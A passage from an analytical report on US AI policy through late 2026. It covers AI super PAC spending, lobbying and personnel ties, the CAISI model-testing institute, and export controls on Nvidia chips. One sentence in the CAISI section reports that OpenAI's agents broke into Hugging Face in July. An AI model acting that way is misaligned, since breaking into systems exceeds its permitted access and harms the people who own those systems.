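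Leading the Future may have had an earlier effect on the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed a much weaker version of the bill a month after the group announced that it would oppose Bores. But the timing proves little, and she had a simpler reason to weaken the bill, because California had just passed a milder law that New York could match.

### The November midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. By July, AI interests had committed much more, at least $265 million through super PACs, according to Quartz (2026), though some of that was for state races, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

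The networks became cautious after the Bores race. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. The cryptocurrency industry does the same, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) explains why this makes a super PAC look powerful. Fairshake backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but its candidate was already the favorite in 74 of those wins, and its candidates won only 10 of 18 competitive races.

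Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was the $4.8 million its affiliates spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Public First overstated its success when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won both chambers, and most Republicans backed by either network lost. One was Rhett Marques, who lost to the Democratic incumbent in Alabama after Public First spent $960,000 helping him win the Republican primary. Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans and he lost his seat, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.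 But a Democratic wave could also explain his loss.

Observers disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in important races. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that AI was rarely the headline issue. The ballot measures support Chow on data centers, but someone who votes against a data center because it is noisy and might raise electricity bills doesn't necessarily have a view on testing frontier models.

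### Whether money bought policy

Lobbying can't explain why Washington first deferred to platforms. Congress passed Section 230 seven years before Google filed its first lobbying report and thirteen years before Facebook did. At most, lobbying helped preserve that policy. The FTC closed its search investigation of Google soon after the company's lobbying spending surged, but the agency's own economists had also advised against a lawsuit, so the timing doesn't show that lobbying caused the decision.

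Spending also tends to rise when a company is in trouble. Google spent a record amount on lobbying in 2018 as Congress grew hostile, and Anthropic expanded its lobbying while it was fighting the Trump administration. A large budget can therefore indicate that a company is losing. Axios (2025) observed that Nvidia won important concessions in 2025 while spending far less than other large technology companies.

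*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* argues that federal policy in 2025 mirrored the interests of the biggest spenders. The claim has some support, since Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted fewer state AI laws and Trump signed an order against such laws in December. But Republicans such as Ted Cruz favored light regulation of technology long before OpenAI began lobbying, so the companies may have been giving money to people who already agreed with them.

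The companies' clearest request to Congress was to preempt state AI laws, which it has not done. The Senate rejected a proposed ban on such laws before Leading the Future existed. The group has now been spending for more than a year, and the three leading AI bills in Congress would all still leave stronger state laws in place. Large donations have also bought little protection from the administration, which delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 despite the Brockmans' $25 million.

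One reason may be that money can block a bill more easily than it can pass one, since a single reluctant committee chair can stop a bill. Platforms only had to keep the legal protection they already had, whereas AI developers need a new law to escape state rules. If blocking is easier, lobbying may matter most in the campaign against the new federal bills, where AI developers would be defending existing law.

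### Industry against industry

The usual theory of regulatory capture is that an industry gets its way because it cares intensely about a rule while the public barely pays attention. The theory works best when the companies agree. Anthropic's $40 million disproves the claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy nonprofit, made to POGO.

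Platforms had corporate opponents too. Film studios and record companies fought Google over copyright, and Microsoft supported antitrust complaints about Google's search engine. But these companies wanted rules for another company's business. It is hard to find a large platform that, before 2016, spent tens of millions of dollars campaigning for stricter regulation of its own main product.

Skeptics think Anthropic wants regulation partly because it would hurt rivals. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors", James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the New York Post. That could be part of the motive, but it does not explain why OpenAI's president and investors have paid to fight rules that the company could easily afford. If regulation mainly protected the leading AI companies, they would have more reason to join Anthropic than to oppose it.

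The split between the two networks gives lawmakers more freedom, since one who angers one network may get help from the other, as Bores did. But it is a poor substitute for public representation, because both networks depend heavily on people who profit from frontier AI, and their dispute is mostly about safety rules and state powers. People worried about a landlord's screening software or a chatbot's use of private conversations have no comparable backer.

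### Public opinion in 2015 and 2026

In the platform era, companies could influence Congress through their popularity as well as their money. In January 2012, Google put a black bar over its logo and asked users to oppose two bills against online piracy, which film studios and record companies had lobbied for. Seven million people signed its petition, and congressional leaders shelved both bills within days.

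Three years later, the Pew Research Center found that more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2019, the share among all adults had fallen from 71 percent to 50. AI developers inherited that distrust and have added to it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, most people worried about the companies' safety record and favored slower development. The questions differ from Pew's, but millions of people seem unlikely to sign a petition to protect OpenAI from regulation.

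Opinion on data centers was less hostile in the spring. Fortune reports that only about a third of Americans told Pew in March 2026 that the centers did more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life. The near-unanimous ballot results in November suggest either that views hardened over the summer or that people feel differently when a data center is nearby.

Politicians who left internet platforms alone before 2016 were doing roughly what voters wanted and didn't need to be bribed or bullied into it, whereas those who leave AI developers alone now are going against most of the public. They may sincerely believe in light regulation, or be unable to agree on a bill, but they can no longer cite the industry's popularity to justify their restraint. Sam Altman conceded in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

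## Personnel ties, expertise and the safety institutes

Lobbying and election reports don't cover people who move between companies and government. About 250 people moved between Google or associated companies and the federal government or national politics during the Obama years, and technology investors have shaped much of Trump's AI policy. Such moves can make officials too sympathetic to an industry, but they are also one of the few ways a government can get staff who understand a new technology.

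### Google and the Obama White House

Employees of Google and of two firms backed by its chairman, Eric Schmidt, visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Google's White House Meetings*. Google employees made 363 of those visits. The count excludes state dinners and other large events.

The visitor logs list names but no topics. Johanna Shelton, one of Google's top lobbyists, attended 94 of the meetings, so The Intercept (2016) infers that a good share of them were lobbying. Hundreds of other meetings look more like consulting. When the government's health insurance website failed at launch in 2013, for example, most of the recruits who repaired it came from Google. Google said Microsoft and Comcast visited about as often, but didn't explain how it had counted.

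The visits increased in almost every year, from 32 in 2009 to 97 in 2014. Critics noticed that they increased around the time the FTC was deciding whether to sue Google over search, but the 2014 total came well after the FTC had closed the case.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Google's US Revolving Door* lists 258 job moves between Google and the government as of April 2016. It defines these moves broadly, counting those that involved election campaigns or law firms and lobbyists that worked for Google, people who held another job in between, and Google executives who sat on federal advisory boards without leaving the company. The researchers searched LinkedIn profiles and news reports, and they warn that the list is incomplete. Fortune (2016) reported that Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, helped fund the project. That is a good reason to check the method, though the visitor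 logs are the government's own records.

In The Intercept's version of the data, 197 people left government for Google or organizations tied to it, and 55 moved the other way. Moves out of government raise the worry that officials go easy on a future employer. The FTC is the most awkward case. Robert Mahini left its general counsel's office to become Google's senior policy counsel in late 2012, at the height of the agency's investigation into Google search. Joshua Wright, who became a commissioner in 2013, had co-written Google-funded papers that urged the agency not to sue the company. He had to stay out of Google matters while in office, and then joined Google's main antitrust law firm.

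People who join the government from industry keep their friendships and assumptions. In 2010, the White House reprimanded Andrew McLaughlin, a former Google executive, for discussing policy with Google from a personal email account. The Tech Transparency Project also found that four officials had met with Google at the White House within two years of leaving the company. Those meetings may have broken Obama's ethics rules.

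The Intercept found no evidence that anyone traded a favor for a job. It suggests instead that when officials and a company take advice from the same people, "policy drift can occur with nobody explicitly choosing the direction". This is plausible, but the policy of deference is older than Google, so such drift, like lobbying, explains only how the policy lasted.

### Investors and safety advocates

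Nobody has published a comparable count for AI. Trump's White House stopped releasing visitor logs in 2017 and did not release them in 2025 either, so the evidence covers only a few prominent people.

David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, ran the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Sriram Krishnan, who worked with him, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later helped fund Leading the Future. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, came from Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

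Sacks had the most obvious conflict of interest. He stayed at Craft while advising the president, after selling some holdings and obtaining ethics waivers for others. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money. The number exaggerates the problem, because almost any software start-up now has some tie to AI. But the waivers show that the White House knew about a conflict and accepted it.

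Biden's advisers tended to have ties to people worried about catastrophic risk. In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety research, provided much of Horizon's money. Open Philanthropy's own money came largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon said it did not push fellows toward any policy. Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, had worked at a Georgetown University center that Open Philanthropy paid to set up.

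Two senior officials later joined Anthropic: Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

By mid-2026 both groups had lost influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sacks had moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both from finance, took on larger roles. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. These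 officials have fewer ties to AI companies than Sacks did, but they also know less about the technology. Axios noted that the national cyber director's head of policy was leaving too, a further loss of technical expertise.

### Who stopped the draft order

On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before release. That morning Sacks, who had already left his White House post, called the president to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Trump then canceled the signing. Pigman (2026) adds in *Who killed Trump's AI order* that the call surprised White House staff, who had thought Sacks supported the order.

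Reports differ on who else was involved. Semafor named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg alongside Sacks, and *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also gave Zuckerberg a key role. Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign the order, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Both the industry and the White House were divided. According to Semafor, OpenAI supported the order, while the order's opponents had allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

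Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a 30-day window. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with shortening the period, keeping the scheme voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, had also pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. The leaked May draft already contained a similar clause, so this was hardly a new concession.

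The clearest effect of the lobbying was therefore to shorten a voluntary review by 60 days. This might have happened without Sacks, because Axios reports that Trump himself was not keen on the earlier order. The lobbying also did not protect the industry for long, since the export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the signing.

### Shared belief and conflict of interest

Sacks may simply have believed what he told the president. That month he had said on his podcast that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because developers were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. Most start-ups in a venture portfolio will never train a frontier model, so the order would not have affected them directly. His financial interest in this decision was probably smaller than his list of investments suggests.

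A conflict of interest exists whether or not money influenced anyone's decision. Ethics rules focus on whether an official could profit from a decision because motives are hard to prove. The usual remedy is to sell the investment or stay out of the decision, but neither addresses shared beliefs. An adviser who owned no shares could have made the same decision, and presidents are entitled to appoint people who agree with them.

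The same distinction applies to the safety advocates. A fellow paid by a philanthropy has no stake in a company's share price, although the funder may have one. The fellow may still hear only from people who expect a catastrophe. Consulting other advisers helps correct this, as does evidence from someone outside the debate.

The May episode did badly by that measure because Sacks bypassed the officials who had worked on the order. He also belongs to the council that Trump has since asked for a report on AI's risks. Schmidt, then Google's chairman, sat on the same council under Obama.

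### Expertise in the platform era

Congress once had a source of technical advice that did not depend on companies. From the early 1970s, its Office of Technology Assessment wrote long reports for committees, overseen by a board with equal numbers of members from each party. In 1994 it published a study of privacy and security on computer networks. The new Republican majority ended the office's funding in 1995, which saved about $22 million a year. Congress passed Section 230 a few months later.

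One event does not fully explain the other, since the office could only advise and few people in Congress foresaw how courts would read the law. The office's absence probably mattered more in the following two decades, when committees had to question executives about products that many members barely understood. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, did not set up a sizable technology assessment team until 2019.

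The FTC was also short of technologists. Ed Felten became its first chief technologist around the time of the Google Buzz case. As late as 2019, the agency told Congress that it had five full-time technologists and about 40 people working on privacy and data security to cover the whole economy. The shortage helps explain why it relied on outside accountants to check Facebook. Lina Khan created an Office of Technology at the FTC in 2023.

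### From Bletchley to CAISI

The government began building expertise much earlier with AI than it had with internet platforms, mainly because people in the AI industry said their own products might be catastrophic, and no platform executive had said anything comparable about a social network. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

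That November, Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". During the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, and Britain turned a government task force into its own institute.

The American institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency that writes standards and generally cannot force companies to adopt them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before and after release. The institute also set up a task force with experts from agencies including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

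The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would focus more on the commercial potential of AI. FedScoop described its main job as "more or less the same". Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name that February.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements that let CAISI evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reports that CAISI had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the new administration's priorities. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply a version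 with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Some of the testing is done in classified settings.

### A difficult year for the testers

CAISI had trouble keeping a director in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and dropped him within days. The department told the Daily Signal only that it had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to a Washington Post account repeated by MeriTalk, officials removed Burns after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within a few months, and NIST's director has also been running CAISI.

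If the Post is right, the government gave up an expert to avoid a personnel tie, or at least a tie to a company it disliked. The administration had been much more relaxed about Sacks. Judging frontier models nearly requires experience at a frontier developer, so a rule against hiring from developers would leave very few candidates. Having hires sell their shares and stay out of decisions on a former employer would be a more practical safeguard.

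In June, as control of testing shifted toward the security agencies, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed that the National Security Agency should help examine models, but argued that CAISI's published work benefited other researchers and that CAISI had used it to warn businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

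CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most people still know it as CAISI. Two former officials said the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

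CAISI needs more money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, less than half of what Meta spends on federal lobbying in a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* had estimated a similar amount, $67 million to $155 million, for a much larger center, plus at least $155 million to set it up, partly for secure computing facilities.

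Recruitment is slow elsewhere in government too. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports that the US Tech Force, which the administration launched in December 2025 to attract technical talent, had brought in 10 people by late May.

### The comparison with Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than CAISI, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States. The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at about an eighth of the British figure, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says Britain spends almost six times as much and employs more than three times as many people.

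The British institute also seems to find more vulnerabilities than CAISI. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several that the institute discovered and none from CAISI. This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because CAISI may have given the companies classified findings that they could not publish.

Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. Transformer argues that the British one has more influence anyway, because it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and its findings feed into regulation. If so, CAISI's weakness has as much to do with money and its standing in government as with its lack of legal powers.

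### Testing without the power to compel

CAISI is a real departure from the platform era. No federal agency tested Facebook's News Feed before its launch in 2006, and the FTC learned about Google Buzz when the public did. Officials can now examine some of the most powerful AI models while developers still have time to fix them, which partly answers Collingridge's dilemma.

CAISI depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests. They can refuse to renew an agreement, withhold a model or ignore a recommendation, and CAISI cannot fine them for it. Because it needs their goodwill to get access to future models, it also has a reason to be lenient when it evaluates current ones. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where federal officials crash-test cars, publish the results and write standards that manufacturers must follow.

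An adviser without legal power can still have influence by publishing, as the Office of Technology Assessment did, because customers, journalists and legislators can act on its findings. By that standard, the June 2026 order to stop publishing damaged CAISI more than either of its name changes. CAISI can still advise officials privately, but Congress and the public have to trust what the companies and the White House tell them.

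Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into a bank's computers would help thieves. CAISI could withhold such details and still publish what kinds of danger it tested for, how long it had to test and whether the developer fixed the problems it found.

Some members of both parties want a stronger system. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Obernolte said the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop. In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Congress could do some of this without settling the larger argument over licenses. A law giving CAISI the right to test frontier models and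 publish a summary would make participation mandatory for companies without changing who makes release decisions.

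## Export controls on AI chips

The Commerce Department can't make developers submit models to CAISI, but since October 2022 it has used export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. The controls legally bind Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, and have cost it billions of dollars, so they are strong evidence against the claim that US AI policy is deferential. But the government has also loosened them several times, usually in ways Nvidia wanted.

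### Scores, licenses and foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export license mainly by scoring their speed. It multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since 2023, any chip scoring 4,800 or more has needed a license for export to China, and until 2026 BIS normally refused to grant one.

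TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but the US government can still restrict their sale under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Every leading chip factory needs some of these American inputs, so the government can control a sale between two foreign companies. BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a license to sell it American technology.

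| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | 5,000 and 15,800 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | 5,000 and 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Allowed until April 2025 and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Restricted |

The 2022 rule restricted only chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips. The second condition made sense because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. But it let Nvidia keep selling equally fast chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800, which score the same as the chips they replaced. A year later, BIS dropped the connection test and set a lower cutoff score of 2,400 for some slower chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to score just below that cutoff. The H20 was poor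 at training models, but its fast memory made it good at running trained ones.

Nvidia complied with the export controls by designing chips to fit the published limits, a response that any numerical rule encourages. This allowed it to keep a large Chinese business for more than two years while the rules were supposedly getting stricter.

### The diffusion rule

In its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies in the top tier could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps on how many they could import, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. American companies that wanted to build beyond the caps had to keep 75 percent of their AI computing power in the top tier.

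The rule was also the first to restrict exports of model weights. Outside the embargoed countries, only companies based in top-tier countries could store the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, and only in data centers that met strict security standards. Unlike the earlier chip controls, this would have put direct duties on frontier developers.

The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. Seven Republican senators had complained that it would push countries toward cheap Chinese alternatives. Their concern had merit because the rule capped even friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. But BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*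 (2026). In the meantime, companies were unsure which parts still applied.

### Selling the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could not easily sell elsewhere. Three months later the government told Nvidia it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

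A larger concession followed in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20. In January, BIS issued a rule that let it consider licenses for such chips case by case, with conditions on security and supply to American buyers.

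The payments to the Treasury, a quarter of the chips' price, are hard to justify on security grounds. They do not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, and if a chip is harmless, there was no reason to restrict it. They also raise legal questions, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids fees for export license applications. This may be why Trump called the payment a tariff.

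Nvidia's influence is one explanation for these reversals. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump shortly before the H20 decision, and the company was rapidly expanding its lobbying. Trade talks may also explain them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20's release to a deal over Chinese rare earth magnets, and ABC News dates the later easing to Trump's October 2025 summit with Xi Jinping. A third explanation is the policy argument that Chinese developers who buy American chips stay dependent on American technology and give less business to Huawei. These explanations are compatible, so the reversals are only moderate evidence that industry pressure works. Taking a share of the revenue also resembles what Heath calls a chokepoint state more than it resembles the deference shown to platforms.

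### Megaspeed and the hearings

In November 2026 attention turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and was suspected of diverting some to China. Jensen Huang resigned after reports that he had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive accused of spying for China. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Alice Huang was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he had never given her confidential information.

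In May 2025 Huang told reporters there was no evidence that chips were being diverted. Under questioning, he later conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis now estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That would be roughly a million chips of the H100's generation. If the estimate is even half right, the rules have restricted exports much less than their text requires.

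Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Warren's question matters more for judging Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments and agencies, including his own, had for months supported putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). The Commerce Department runs that list, and if it resisted adding Megaspeed, that was a plain case of deference. But Bessent may be shifting blame to a colleague, and investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting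 a suspect.

Lutnick has not yet given his account in public. He is due to testify on December 17, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia in criminal smuggling cases as a witness, not as the focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

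The White House stayed close to Nvidia throughout. Huang told senators that while he was out of his job, Trump had phoned him twice and Vice President Vance had offered to let officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

### Chips rented from abroad

Export law mainly governs where goods go, so a Chinese company that could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet did not need to smuggle one. BIS moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. In its announcement, BIS (2026) makes the odd admission that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is at least consistent with Bessent's account.

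Morrison Foerster explains that the rule still regulates chip exports rather than contracts to rent computing power. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with computing power with a combined score above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work across several buildings. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license or risk losing access to future exports.

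The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or canceled since the rule came out. The firm expects Chinese developers to train their models in China and run them abroad.

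### The defense bill

Congress is trying to make the controls harder for a president to relax. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three measures that congressional leaders have agreed to add to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
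- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules.

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop an earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, reminded Huang of this at the hearing and said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against him. That is roughly what the company spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so the figure probably overstates what it spent against this one bill.

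Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were still lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. On November 30, Nvidia said it would support limits set by Congress and promised tighter checks on the cloud companies that use its chips, according to Stepansky's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, gave approval on December 3. As of December 4, Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

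Nvidia blocked a chip bill in 2025, so the scandal probably explains the different outcome in 2026. If so, platform companies may have kept their influence for so long partly because they faced no comparable scandal before 2016.

### Who pays and who gains

It is hard to find a federal rule from the platform era that cost Google or Facebook as much as the H20 decision cost Nvidia. But US policy did not cause all of Nvidia's lost sales. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 in 2025. In November 2026 Nvidia itself stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its latest quarter, Faisal reports. Because Nvidia's best chips are scarce, it can usually sell them to other buyers. Its share price rose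 more than 1,300 percent between ChatGPT's launch and its peak in October 2026.

Frontier developers have lost much less. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so they lose few customers there because of the controls. The controls also leave more chips for other buyers and fewer for Chinese competitors. The GAIN AI Act, which Anthropic supported, would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips. The November rule's exemption for American companies also helps US cloud providers compete with local ones in countries such as Malaysia.

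Chip controls do not always benefit American AI companies. OpenAI needs US approval for the chips in its planned data center in Abu Dhabi, and the diffusion rule would have limited where American companies could build. But the chip controls now in force do not require developers to test models, report accidents or delay releases, and they do not limit what a company can train on the chips it has.

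### Strict abroad and lenient at home

US officials in the platform era wanted American internet services to spread. During protests in Iran in 2009, a State Department official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have interrupted its service there. A year later the Treasury loosened sanctions on Iran, Cuba and Sudan, which Washington regarded as enemies, so that American companies could export free email, chat and social networking services to them.

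The chip controls have a closer precedent in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration restricted exports of strong encryption even though it wanted the private sector to lead on internet policy. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners a much weaker one with 40-bit keys. Companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits. The US has therefore combined light domestic rules with strict export controls before, although it had largely abandoned those controls by the time Facebook was founded.

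Support for promoting exports also persists. Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, which is the platform-era argument applied to chips. The administration has its own program to promote AI exports, but Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could approve deals the industry would have pursued anyway.

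People who think Washington is repeating its mistake can accept all of this, because a license for a data center in Malaysia does not protect a teenager using a chatbot in Ohio. The controls even strengthen their case by showing that the government can write detailed technical rules for AI and impose them on a powerful company. That makes it harder to blame the lack of similar rules at home on the difficulty of the subject. Politics is a better explanation, because domestic rules lack the consensus that exists against letting the Chinese military use American AI. Warren told the hearing that whatever people thought of AI regulation generally, she had not met a single American who wanted that.

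Supporters of light-touch regulation can reply that their policy was always about products Americans use, and the AI Action Plan did call for tighter chip controls alongside fewer rules at home. That position is consistent, but its supporters can no longer argue in general that officials know too little about AI to regulate it in advance. A performance threshold for chips is a rule set in advance, and Nvidia's redesigns show that such a rule can work but quickly goes out of date.

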